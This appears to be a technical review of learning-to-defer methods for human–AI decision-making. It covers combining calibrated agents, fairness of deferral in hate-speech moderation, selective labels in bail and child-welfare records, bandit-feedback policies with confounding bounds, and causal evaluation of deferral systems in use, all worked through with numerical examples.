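The model and the doctor are both calibrated. The model assigns a 0.80 probability of illness to 150 patients, of whom 120 are ill, and 0.25 to 40 patients, of whom 10 are ill. The same holds for the doctor. The model alone makes 40 errors, 30 on the patients it rates at 0.80 and 10 on those it rates at 0.25, and the doctor alone also makes 40. The strategy makes 60. Averaging the two probabilities misclassifies the same patients, because the average of 0.80 and 0.25 is 0.525, just above one half.

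The general proof shows that any strategy that does not always follow one agent does worse than every agent in some population. For each agent, some combination of probabilities makes the strategy contradict that agent. Peng and colleagues build a population in which the strategy is wrong on that combination, does worse than that agent, and does no better than any other agent. Mixing these populations, one for each agent, gives a population in which the strategy does worse than every agent.

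Learned deferral can do better here because it uses past outcomes for both decision-makers. Records of these 320 patients would show that the doctor was right on all 150 patients to whom the model gave 0.80, while the model was right on 120. Among the 40 patients at 0.25, the model was right on 30 and the doctor on 10. A rule that defers to the doctor at 0.80 and uses the model's prediction for the rest makes 10 errors. These records show how the two agents' errors are related, which calibration can't show because it describes each agent separately. Peng and colleagues argue that guarantees need either such joint data or independent errors, and a doctor and a model that read the same image are unlikely to err independently.

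However, once trained, this rule is a fixed function of the probabilities, so the theorem implies that there is another population in which both agents are still calibrated but the rule does worse than either agent alone. A deferral rule that works in one hospital may fail in another, even if the doctors and the model are calibrated in both.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that averaging or majority voting usually fails. It concerns accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and Peng and colleagues say it does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers. For squared error, averaging the agents' probabilities never does worse than the worst agent. The setting resembles the common practice of showing people a model's probability and letting them decide. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which most studies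 of human–AI collaboration did not find complementarity.

Nalisnick and colleagues raise a related worry about deferral. The finer the distinctions a human can make, the more precisely the rule must predict where the human is right, until the human may become unnecessary. This seems too strong for many tasks, because a rule can learn that a radiologist is good at reading images with support devices without being able to predict the right answer for any of them. Nalisnick and colleagues' comparison with methods that combine the human's and the model's answers is more informative. Those methods can use the doctor's private information because they have the doctor's answer, while a deferral rule must choose before anyone asks the doctor. However, combining answers requires a human answer on every case.

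### Who bears the errors

A more accurate system may still concentrate its errors on one group of people. This concern was part of the original case for learning to defer. Madras and colleagues argued that a developer who checks only the model for bias overlooks the person who receives its deferred cases. If that person treats some group unfairly, the model should keep more of that group's cases when it can judge them better.

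In Mozannar and Sontag's hate-speech test, the system that deferred by comparing confidence had a wider gap in false positive rates between dialects than either the classifier alone (0.226) or an even-handed expert. The table also gives the results for their two less even-handed experts.

| Simulated expert | Expert alone | Confidence comparison | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both kinds of tweet | 0.03 | 0.449 | 0.294 |
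| Less accurate on African-American English | 0.071 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 0.084 | 0.15 | 0.231 |

The fairest system used the expert with the largest gap, but its accuracy was 90.60%, compared with 93.22% for the system built the same way with the expert who had the smallest gap. Hiring a fairer moderator therefore does not necessarily make the system fairer. The joint loss gave a smaller gap than confidence comparison for two of the experts and a larger gap for the third.

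A team can have a larger gap in false positive rates between groups than either the classifier or the expert alone if deferral corrects mistakes for only one group. Suppose there are 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 100 other harmless tweets. The classifier wrongly flags 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, a gap of 0.20, and the expert wrongly flags 6% of each. If the classifier is unsure only about the 20 tweets it wrongly flagged in the second group, the system defers just those, and the expert flags about one of them. The gap grows to 0.39, although the system flags no more tweets in African-American English than the classifier did.

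The published gaps do not show whether this happened or whether more harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than before. In the first case, the rule should defer more of the tweets that the classifier confidently flags, whereas in the second, the system has harmed people whose tweets the classifier alone would not have flagged. An audit therefore needs the whole system's false positive rate for each group, as well as the difference between them. Equalising total error rates, as the integer program of Mozannar and colleagues can do, is not enough, because two groups can have the same error rate even if one mostly suffers false positives and the other mostly goes unprotected from real abuse.

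## How can a deferral rule be learned when some outcomes are never seen?

An audit of false positives works only if someone can find out which tweets were harmless. In many workplaces, the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge releases that defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Leitão and colleagues describe the same problem in online purchases, where a shop can discover fraud only in the purchases it accepted. Such records have **selective labels**. Unlike records with missing expert answers, they have a human decision for every case but lack the true outcome for many. Learning a deferral rule requires true outcomes to estimate both the classifier's accuracy and the expert's.

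### What the visible cases hide

Suppose 1,000 defendants look alike in the court's records. Half of them have family support, which the judge notices in the courtroom but nobody writes down. If released, 10% of the supported defendants would reoffend, and 70% of the others. The judge releases 400 of the supported defendants and 100 of the others. A classifier that uses only the records must make the same prediction for all 1,000, and its best prediction is that they will not reoffend. The judge is right if he or she releases someone who would not reoffend or jails someone who would.

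| Judge's decision | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | Classifier right | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 500 | 110 | 390 | 390 |
| Jailed | 500 | 290 | 210 | 290 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 680 |

The court can fill in only the first row. On those 500 people, the classifier and the judge are both right 78% of the time, because the judge released all of them and the classifier would too. Across all cases, the classifier is right 60% of the time and the judge 68%. A rule trained only on the visible cases will leave every case to the classifier if there is even a tiny penalty for using the judge's time. The system then makes 80 more errors per thousand cases than the judge would.

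Labelling every jailed defendant as someone who would have reoffended is an unreliable way to fill in the missing outcomes, because it never counts a jailing as a mistake. With these labels, the judge's score becomes 89% and the classifier's 39%, so the rule defers every defendant to the judge. That is the better choice here, but the rule would also defer everyone to a judge who jailed people by tossing a coin.

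### Borrowing outcomes from a lenient judge

Some judges release more people than others, so outcomes that are missing under a strict judge are often visible under a lenient one. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), who gave the selective-labels problem its name, used this fact in a method called contraction. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to bail decisions in New York City. Contraction needs a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that the judges face similar defendants. It works as follows:

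1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judge. Their outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the risk that the classifier predicts.
3. On paper, jail the riskiest until the share still free equals the share that a stricter judge releases.
4. Compare the reoffences among those still free with the reoffences among the people the stricter judge released.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 reoffend. The classifier selects the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, and 90 of those 200 did reoffend. Detaining them would leave 700 people released, of whom 90 reoffend, compared with 120 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

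The comparison remains valid even if the judges use private information, because it doesn't require released and jailed people to be alike. However, the classifier might have released some of the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed. Nobody knows what they would have done, so contraction counts them as jailed. It therefore tests the classifier only at release rates below the lenient judge's, and only in combination with that judge's decisions to jail.

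If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient one would jail and 200 more, the same comparison also shows that the strict judge's accuracy is between 64% and 74%. Of those 200 people, 60 would have reoffended, the difference between the 180 reoffenders among the lenient judge's releases and the 120 among the strict judge's. The strict judge is therefore right on 580 releases, on 60 of the 200 extra jailings, and on anywhere from none to all of the 100 people both judges would jail.

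A deferral rule needs such figures for each kind of defendant, so it needs many cases of each kind under both judges. Leitão and colleagues suggest that a human–AI system could be built with less data, using the trade-off between the share of cases a decision-maker rejects and the share that are accepted and then go wrong. Both shares can be observed without knowing how the rejected cases would have turned out.

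### Agreement among experts as a label

Contraction can't help with people whom every judge jails. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose treating that unanimity as information. They study a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The recorded outcome is whether the authorities later removed the child from the home, and it exists only for investigated reports. It is also a narrow measure of risk, because some children in danger can be helped without being removed, and the investigation itself may lower the danger.

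The idea is to learn from the experts where they agree with one another and from the recorded outcome everywhere else. But usually only one worker handles each call, so nobody can observe agreement directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the worker's decision and keep the calls on which it gives one decision a probability of at least, say, 95%. If the model is calibrated, workers made the predicted decision on at least 95% of those calls, whatever kind of model it is. The researchers draw no conclusion about disagreement on calls the model can't predict, because it may just be a poor model.

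High certainty could also come from a single worker. If one person handles all the night calls and always investigates a certain kind, the model will predict those decisions confidently, even though no colleague ever decided such a call. To detect this, the method estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past cases counted slightly more in training. It then ranks the workers from most to least influential and computes the average rank, weighted by influence. Four equally influential workers give an average of 2.5. If one worker has 70% of the influence and the others 10% each, the average is 1.6. A low average is a reason not to treat the model's certainty as agreement among workers.

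De-Arteaga and colleagues report that call workers treated as high-risk some cases that a model trained on removals from the home did not, and that learning from agreement significantly improved precision on those cases. In their deferral version, the system passes calls in the high-agreement set to a worker and specialises on the rest. This division of labour is odd because it uses staff time on the calls where a model can already predict the worker's decision, but it makes sense where workers have good reasons for their decisions that the outcome data don't capture.

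The approach assumes that when experts agree, they are correct. Suppose workers decline to investigate 98% of calls of some kind, 20% of the children concerned are in danger, and the choice of which calls to investigate is unrelated to the danger. The workers are right about 79% of the time, but they appear to be right 98% of the time when agreement is used as the label. A deferral rule trained on such labels can't detect an error that all the experts share. De-Arteaga and colleagues state that the recorded data can't validate the assumption. They compare decisions across demographic groups, which can reveal a possible shared bias but can't show whether the assumption holds.

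### Learning from the reward of the action taken

In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) ask which action earns the highest reward instead of who was right. Each past case has features *x*, an action *a* chosen by a person, and a reward *r* between 0 and 1 for that action, but the rewards of the other actions are unknown. This is called bandit feedback, by analogy with a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played.

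This change of question helps with selective labels because the reward for a rejection is often fixed by definition. In fraud detection, as Leitão and colleagues explain, a declined purchase earns nothing whether or not it was fraudulent, so its reward is always zero. In court, however, a fixed reward for jailing means that jailing a harmless person counts the same as jailing a dangerous one.

A rule that chooses actions is called a policy. Write π₀(*a* | *x*) for the probability that the person chose action *a* in a case like *x*, and π(*a* | *x*) for the probability that a new policy would choose it. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new policy's average reward over *N* records is

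$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

A record counts only if the new policy might have taken the same action, and it is given more weight if the person rarely took that action. Suppose an officer reviews eight loan applications, lending to salaried applicants with probability 0.75 and to self-employed ones with probability 0.25. A repaid loan has a reward of 1, a default 0 and a refusal 0.5. The new policy lends to everyone.

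| Applicants | Result | Reward | Weight | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 salaried | lent, repaid | 1 | 1/0.75 = 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1 salaried | lent, defaulted | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1 salaried | refused | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 self-employed | lent, repaid | 1 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 4 |
| 3 self-employed | refused | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.67, so the estimate is 6.67/8, or 0.83. A plain average over the four loans would give 0.75, because it doesn't correct for self-employed people being half of the applicants but only a quarter of the borrowers. The estimate is unbiased, but a single outcome can change it a lot. If the one self-employed borrower had defaulted, it would be 0.33. Gao and colleagues limit this sensitivity by capping the weights at 10. They estimate the officer's probabilities with a separate model, since nobody records them.

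To add deferral, let *d*(*x*) be the probability that the system passes a case to the human and *C*(*x*) the cost of the human's time. Training maximises

$$\sum_{i} d(x_i)\,\big(r_i-C(x_i)\big)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

The human's term is not reweighted, because the records already show what happens when the human decides. As with ordinary deferral, developers can fix the policy first and then learn *d*, or train both together. If there are several experts with different strengths, the method also has to correct for which expert was assigned each case, which is easy if the court assigned judges at random.

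Gao and colleagues report that their combined systems beat both the human and the algorithm alone. They tested them on data with several correct labels per item, giving a reward of 1 for choosing any correct label, and used both simulated and real human answers. Because the original data contain every label, they could score actions that nobody had taken.

### The assumption about the human's reasons

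The method rests on several assumptions. The people who made the past decisions must also be the ones who receive the deferred cases. Every action the policy might take must have had some chance of being taken before, or computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. By far the most important assumption is that nothing outside the recorded features influenced both the human's choice and the outcome. Such an influence is called an unobserved confounder, and Gao and colleagues say that data alone generally can't show whether one exists.

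Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, relax the second of these requirements. When people always choose the same action for some kind of case, the rewards of the alternatives can't be inferred, so the researchers treat the consistent choice as a sign of expertise, as De-Arteaga and colleagues do. They also detect cases unlike anything in the training data and send them to a person, reasoning that people often adapt better to new situations. According to their abstract, these extensions make the team more robust. Their method still requires that there be no confounders.

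That requirement conflicts with the main reason for deferring. In the loan records, self-employed applicants have an estimated reward of 1 if the policy lends to them and 0.5 if it refuses. The officer lends to a quarter of them and so earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625. This is a weighted average of the two rewards, so it can't exceed the higher one. The same holds for every kind of case if the officer's choices depend only on *x*.

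As with ordinary classification, the human can then help only where the model is worse than the best possible model. Gao and colleagues (2021) accept this limit. They explicitly exclude private information because it would violate their assumption, and they found that a more powerful model is likely to shrink the gain from adding the human.

If the human does have private information, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the example of the 1,000 defendants, let the reward be 1 for a release without reoffending, 0 for a release with reoffending, and 0.5 for a jailing. The judge released half the defendants, so each released person has a weight of 2, and the estimated average reward for releasing everyone is 2 × 390/1,000, or 0.78. The true value is 0.60. Weighting doesn't correct the estimate because the released people in this group were safer for a reason that nobody recorded. The judge's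 average reward is 0.64, which is below the estimate, so the system would take over every case even though the judge does better.

The figure of 0.64 for the value of deferring is trustworthy. It comes straight from the records without any weighting, and private information can't bias it as long as the judge keeps deciding as before. Only the value of acting without the judge is in doubt.

### Putting a limit on hidden influence

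Without any assumption about the confounders, the records say very little about what would happen to the people who were jailed. Researchers therefore assume a limit on how strongly the hidden information can affect the decision. Let *e(x)* be the share of people with features *x* whom the judge released, and *e(x,u)* the share among those who also have the hidden feature *u*. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the two odds differ by at most a factor Λ:

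$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

If Λ = 1, hidden information does not affect the decisions. In the bail example, the judge released half the group, which is odds of 1. Defendants with family support had an 80% chance of release, or odds of 4, and the others had a 20% chance, or odds of 1/4. Both differ from the group's odds by a factor of 4, so the true Λ is 4.

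The limit gives a range of estimates instead of a single one. With Λ = 4, each released person had a true chance of release between 0.2 and 0.8, and so represents between 1.25 and 5 defendants. These weights must still add up to 1,000. The estimated reward of releasing everyone is lowest when 100 of the people who reoffended have a weight of 5 and the other 400 released people have a weight of 1.25. The 390 who did not reoffend then represent 487.5 defendants, so the reward is 0.49. The reward is highest, at 0.86, when 100 people who did not reoffend have a weight of 5 and the other 400 have a weight of 1.25.

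The last column of the table shows which option has the highest guaranteed reward if jailing everyone earns 0.50 and asking the judge earns 0.64.

| Assumed Λ | Lowest reward of releasing everyone | Highest | Best guaranteed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | release |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.84 | release |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.86 | ask the judge |
| no limit | 0.39 | 0.89 | ask the judge |

At Λ = 2 the range misses the true value of 0.60, and the system confidently makes the wrong choice. If Λ is too high, the system sends the judge cases that the model could have handled. The right value can't be determined from the records, so someone who knows the court has to estimate how much its judges see that the files omit.

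### Deferral methods that use the limit

Several methods combine this limit with deferral. Gao and Yin (2025) take the worst-case approach. Their method trains the policy against the least favorable weights that Λ allows, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*. Li and colleagues object that such weights are unstable, since a few rare records can dominate the result. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, use Mozannar and Sontag's cost-sensitive loss. Because there are no true labels to supply the costs, they use a causal model to estimate costs that hold up under a bounded amount of hidden confounding. An older and simpler rule, from Jesson and colleagues (2021), defers whenever the range of possible differences between two actions includes zero. In the bail example at Λ = 4, release minus jail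 lies between −0.01 and 0.36, so the rule defers.

Li and colleagues build a training target from the ranges themselves. In their example, a patient's outcome lies between 5 and 15 without a treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. The target has two parts:

- The deferral probability is the length of the overlap divided by the length of the union. The overlap runs from 8 to 15 and the union from 5 to 18, so this is 7/13, or 0.54.
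- The action probabilities come from the midpoints, 10 and 13. A softmax of their difference, scaled down by the length of the union, gives 0.61 for treating and 0.39 for not treating.

A network then learns to predict these numbers from the patient's features, using the asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues, and the system takes the option with the highest number. Li and colleagues contrast their target with the deferral cost of Ghoummaid and Shalit, which includes the patient's observed outcome. If the doctor treated, that cost is −12 for an outcome of 17 and −4 for an outcome of 9, while Li and colleagues' target is the same in both cases.

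Stability is an advantage in a small data set, but the observed outcome is the only evidence of how well the doctor does. A target built only from the ranges measures how unsure the model is between two actions. It ignores whether the doctor would choose better, so it is closer to abstention than to learning to defer. Noise in single outcomes would average out over many similar patients.

The target has other odd consequences. In the example above, 0.61 exceeds 0.54, so a system that had learned the target perfectly would treat the patient without asking, despite the large overlap. With two ranges of equal width, the system defers only if one is shifted from the other by no more than about a quarter of that width. If the value of one action is known exactly, as is usual with selective labels, its range is a single point, so the overlap has no length and the deferral probability is zero. In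 the bail example, the target would lead the system to release everyone, for a reward of 0.60 instead of the judge's 0.64.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two problems in which both actions have uncertain outcomes. The first used synthetic data with a true Λ of about 12, and they varied the assumed Λ from 1.1 to 55. Across this range, their method had lower regret than nearly all the other learned policies, while the methods of Gao and Yin and of Ghoummaid and Shalit got much worse when the assumed Λ was far from the true value. The second used IHDP, a benchmark that combines real records with simulated outcomes. Over 200 versions of the data, their method again achieved higher reward than nearly all the other learned policies, and it deferred less than a third as often as the method of Ghoummaid and Shalit.

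A method that is insensitive to Λ is valuable because nobody knows the right value in practice. But these tests simulated both the human and the hidden information. The accompanying theorem also bounds the loss relative to the policy that the target defines, so it does not protect against errors in the target. A test with real experts would need cases where someone later learned the outcome of the action not taken.

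## How can a deferral system in use be evaluated?

Suppose a hospital has used a deferral system on 1,000 X-rays and later learns the true findings. Each X-ray received one answer, from either the classifier or the radiologist. To judge how well the system chose between them, the hospital also needs to know whether the other would have been right, but it never saw that answer.

| X-rays | Classifier right | Radiologist right |
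|---|---|---|
| 800 kept | 736 (92%) | 720 (90%), not recorded |
| 200 deferred | 120 (60%), not recorded | 150 (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 856 | 870 |

The hospital's records contain only two of these figures, 92% for the classifier and 75% for the radiologist. A manager who compared them might take the radiologist off the task, which would add 30 errors. The comparison is unfair because the rule deferred the images that were hard for the classifier, and many of those are hard for people too. The records would be the same if the classifier were right on 160 of the deferred images, and in that case deferral would be adding ten errors.

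The difficulty arises because a fixed rule sends every image of a given kind to the same place, so the hospital has no similar images sent elsewhere for comparison. Unlike in the bail example, hidden reasons are not the cause, because the rule uses only recorded inputs.

### The effect of deferring

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral as a medical trial treats a drug. Each case has two potential outcomes. *T*(1) is 1 if the expert would answer correctly and 0 otherwise, and *T*(0) is the same for the classifier. The effect of deferring the case is *T*(1) − *T*(0), which is +1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the classifier would be, and 0 if deferral makes no difference. The average effect on the deferred set is

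$$\tau_{D}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,T(1)-T(0)\;\big|\;r(x)=1\,\big]$$

If the system also runs the classifier on deferred cases and stores its answers, the hospital can compare the expert's accuracy with the classifier's on every deferred case that has a true label. In the example, the expert is right on 75% of these cases and the classifier on 60%, so deferring raises accuracy on them by 15 points. Since 20% of all cases are deferred, the formula for complementarity gives the system an overall gain of 3 points over the classifier alone. If a vendor releases only the overall accuracies of the system and the classifier, the hospital can still recover the 15 points by dividing their difference by the share of cases deferred.

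Palomba and colleagues estimated this effect for seven deferral methods on synthetic data and four real data sets with recorded human answers. The table shows the most accurate method on each data set, at the coverage where its test accuracy was highest, which slightly overstates the gains.

| Task | Coverage | Classifier alone | System | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 68.9% | 90.0% | +35.3 points |
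| CIFAR-10H | 80% | 93.9% | 97.8% | +20.0 points |
| Hate speech | 70% | 87.8% | 93.0% | +17.2 points |
| Chest X-ray, airspace opacity | 40% | 83.2% | 90.2% | +12.3 points |
| Galaxy pictures | 80% | 84.3% | 85.6% | +6.8 points (not significant) |

A large average effect on deferred cases does not mean that the system defers the right number of cases. On hate speech, the effect was largest, at 29.5 points, when the system deferred a tenth of the tweets to people, but system accuracy was then 90.8%, compared with 93.0% when it deferred three tenths. The system defers the tweets with the most to gain first, so the average effect falls as it defers more, even while the additional deferrals still prevent errors. Choosing the threshold with the largest effect, as Palomba and colleagues suggest, would have led to the less accurate of these two settings.

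The same subtraction works for any group of patients. On the chest X-rays at 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women. Only the men's figure was statistically significant, but the researchers' conclusion that the system benefits men but not women is too strong. They tested 665 hypotheses and used a very strict significance threshold to allow for that, and the women's estimates were positive at every coverage. Judging from the published p-values, the gap between the two figures is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance could produce a gap of that size, but it is a reason to collect more women's X-rays.

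For a platform that used to automate every decision, the effect of deferral on the deferred cases measures what its moderators add. A hospital whose radiologists used to read every image instead needs to know whether the classifier does at least as well as they would on the images it does not defer. Finding out requires radiologists to read those images, which is the work the system was meant to save.

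### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Most deferral rules compute a score *K* for each case and defer when it reaches a threshold κ. An image just below the threshold is almost the same as one just above it, yet the classifier answers one and the radiologist the other. Economists use this kind of accident, called a **regression discontinuity**, to study scholarships and other benefits that depend on a cut-off. Palomba and colleagues apply it to deferral when the records hold only one answer per case. The effect at the threshold is the jump in recorded accuracy there:

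$$\tau_{RD}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]\;-\;\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

Here *T* is 1 if the system's answer was right. Suppose the system defers to the radiologist when the score is above 0.6. The classifier is right on 80% of images with scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and on 74% of those from 0.5 to 0.6. The radiologist is right on 79% of images from 0.6 to 0.7 and on 77% of those from 0.7 to 0.8. Because accuracy falls as the score rises on each side, the analyst fits a line to each side and extends both to 0.6, which gives 71% for the classifier and 80% for the radiologist. The estimated effect of deferring at the threshold is therefore 9 points, whereas averaging each side would give 77% and 78%, a difference of one point. In practice, analysts give more weight to cases near the threshold.

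The hospital can use the sign of the effect to decide which way to move the threshold. An effect of +9 points means the radiologist does better than the classifier on borderline images, so the system should defer more of them. At a well-placed threshold, the effect is near zero.

The method requires that both accuracies change smoothly with the score across the threshold. This can fail if a clinic has learned to re-enter a patient's details until the score crosses the threshold, because the images just above it then differ from those just below. The radiologists' effort must not jump at the threshold either. If they read more carefully because the system flagged an image, the jump in accuracy still measures the effect of deferral, but it overstates how accurately they would have read that image under the old routine.

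Nobody can verify the assumption directly, but the data can contradict it. Palomba and colleagues describe three checks:

1. Count the cases on each side. A pile-up just above the threshold suggests that someone is steering cases across it.
2. Look for a jump in something deferral cannot affect, such as the patient's age.
3. Repeat the analysis at false thresholds, where a jump should not appear.

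On the galaxy pictures, the estimates failed the checks on case counts and on false thresholds. The scores had bunched around one value, so a tiny change in score meant a large change in accuracy. For the check on unaffected outcomes, the researchers used coin flips, which make a weak test because they are unrelated to the score and would pass even if someone were manipulating it. In a hospital, patient age or scanner type would be a better choice.

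### What the threshold estimates found

On the synthetic data, the estimates were, as expected, negative at low coverage (−36 points at 20%), where the system deferred cases the classifier handled better, and positive at high coverage (+49 points at 60%). System accuracy peaked at 40% coverage. The estimates at 40% and 50% coverage were −35 and +29 points, but neither was statistically significant, so the method located the best threshold only approximately.

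With real data, most estimates were not distinguishable from zero. For hate speech, only one of 63 combinations of method and coverage gave a significant result, a gain of 35 points at 90% coverage. For the best method on the chest X-rays, the estimate went from −16 to −47 to −7 points as coverage rose from 20% to 30% to 40%. Changes that abrupt are mostly noise, because the test set had fewer than 900 images and the estimate depends mainly on those near the threshold. Palomba and colleagues also note that the classifier and the human were often about equally good near the threshold, which would make the true effect small.

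Even a precise estimate describes only borderline images, not how the classifier would do on the images it was least sure of or how the radiologist would do on routine ones. Two thresholds allow a comparison over a wider range of scores. If one branch of a hospital defers at 0.5 and another at 0.7, then for scores in between, one branch has radiologists' answers and the other has the classifier's. To compare them, the branches must have the same classifier, similar radiologists and accuracies that follow a similar pattern.

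### Sending a few cases the other way at random

*Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) shows how to identify which cases can be compared using a system's records. For each case, the method computes the average probability of a given decision among nearby cases. Under a fixed threshold, this probability is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is about one half. Random routing moves it away from 0 and 1 for other cases, so they can be compared too.

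Suppose the hospital had sent the radiologist a random 10% of the 800 X-rays the classifier kept, and the radiologist had read 72 of those 80 correctly. Each reading stands for ten images, so the estimate for all 800 is 720 correct. Adding the 150 correct readings on deferred images gives an estimated 870 for the radiologist alone, compared with 886 for the system. As in the loan example, the weights are inverse probabilities, but here the hospital chose the probabilities, so no hidden influence can bias them. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same point about randomly switching between two decision algorithms that have both passed review.

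Eighty readings are far too few to detect the classifier's 2-point lead on these images, though, because their margin of error is about 7 points. With 16,000 kept images and 1,600 extra readings, the margin falls to about 1.5 points.

Random routing matters most when a vendor hides the classifier's answers on deferred cases. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, prove that if a system always withholds its answer on some type of case, its accuracy on those cases cannot be estimated without further assumptions, since it could be arbitrarily low. They propose that regulators require vendors to reveal the hidden answer on a small random share of such cases. As an example of the danger, they cite a 2022 investigation by the US road-safety regulator, which by their account found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver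 seconds before a crash. Statistics that count only the time the software was driving would leave out those crashes.

Choe and colleagues estimate accuracy from such partial records with a formula that combines a prediction with a correction:

$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat\mu(x_i)+\frac{o_i}{q_i}\big(s_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

For each case, μ̂ is the predicted chance that the classifier is right, *s* is 1 if it was right, *o* is 1 if its answer was revealed, and *q* is the probability of revealing it. When μ̂ is accurate, the corrections are small, so the large weights add less noise. In simulations with 2,000 cases, the 95% confidence intervals from this formula missed the true value 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals from the prediction alone missed it 91% of the time, and intervals from weighting alone were twice as wide.

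Palomba and colleagues object that deferring at random is impractical or unethical. The objection is strong if the classifier decides a random share of the images it would have deferred, because those patients lose a better reader. It is weak against adding a human reading of an image the classifier kept, or revealing a stored answer while the radiologist still decides.

Where only one decision-maker can act, the hospital can limit the harm by randomising only cases near the threshold, which is called a tie-breaker design. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) models the outcome as one straight line for each option. It finds that randomising a share Δ of cases in the middle makes the estimate 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²) times as efficient as a fixed threshold. The estimate is about 1.2 times as efficient when a fifth of the cases are randomised, 1.6 times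 for a third and 4 times for all of them. If both readers are right about three quarters of the time, measuring the effect to within 5 percentage points takes about 4,600 X-rays with a fixed threshold and 1,150 with full randomisation.

Randomising cases near the threshold adds few errors if the threshold is in the right place. If the better option's advantage grows steadily from zero at the threshold to 10 points at the edge of the randomised band, a coin flip, which picks the worse option half the time, adds 2.5 errors per hundred randomised cases. Owen and Varian suggest randomising the smallest band that reaches a chosen precision. Giving every case outside the band a small chance of being assigned to the other option adds little precision in their model, but it lets the analyst estimate effects for all cases without assuming linear relationships.

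### What to record

These evaluations all depend on records that a hospital can't reconstruct later. For every case, the system should store:

- the classifier's answer and probabilities, including on deferred cases, saved before the expert answers, with a note of whether the expert saw them;
- the deferral score, the threshold in force and the version of each model, since a threshold that moved in March makes a single analysis of the whole year meaningless;
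- the probability of deferral the system used, and the result of the draw if it routed the case at random;
- who answered, what they answered, what information they had, and when the case reached them and came back. Where human feedback is delayed, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, an early evaluation will make the expert look too good if hard cases take longest;
- any manual change of route, such as a nurse sending a kept image to the radiologist anyway;
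- the patient's age, sex and other features fixed before the decision, for the checks at the threshold and for results by group;
- the true outcome, its date and its source, which can't be the radiologist's own reading.

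## Does deferral change how accurate the human is?

A hospital that starts using a deferral system changes its radiologists' work. They read fewer images, the mixture of findings is different, and they know that a model has passed each image on. Standard training assumes that none of this affects how well they read. It estimates their accuracy from answers they gave before the system existed. Write *a*₀(*x*) for a radiologist's recorded accuracy on images like *x*, and *a*_r(*x*) for the accuracy on such images when the deferral rule *r* decides which ones arrive. The assumption is

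$$a_r(x)=a_0(x)\quad\text{for every rule } r.$$

A fall in the radiologist's average accuracy does not by itself contradict this, because the deferred images are not typical ones. The difference between accuracy on the deferred set and average recorded accuracy has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_r(X)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)]}_{\text{different cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a_r(X)-a_0(X)\mid r=1]}_{\text{different behaviour}}$$

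Suppose a radiologist was right on 90% of all recorded X-rays and 80% of those the rule would defer, but is right on only 74% of these when the system actually defers them. Ten points of the 16-point drop come from which cases are deferred, and a good estimate of *a*₀(*x*) already accounts for them. The other six come from a change in how the radiologist reads the same images, which the records don't show. Measuring that change requires an experiment in which people judge the same cases under different conditions.

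### Different cases

The cases a system defers can be harder or easier for people than the average case. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people to each sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bear or boat. A system that compares confidence, trained on crowd workers' recorded answers, had chosen which photographs to pass to people.

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy |
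|---|---|---|
| Told that an AI had delegated them | delegated | 84.5% |
| Not told | delegated | 83.7% |
| Working alone | random, from the whole test set | 67.1% |

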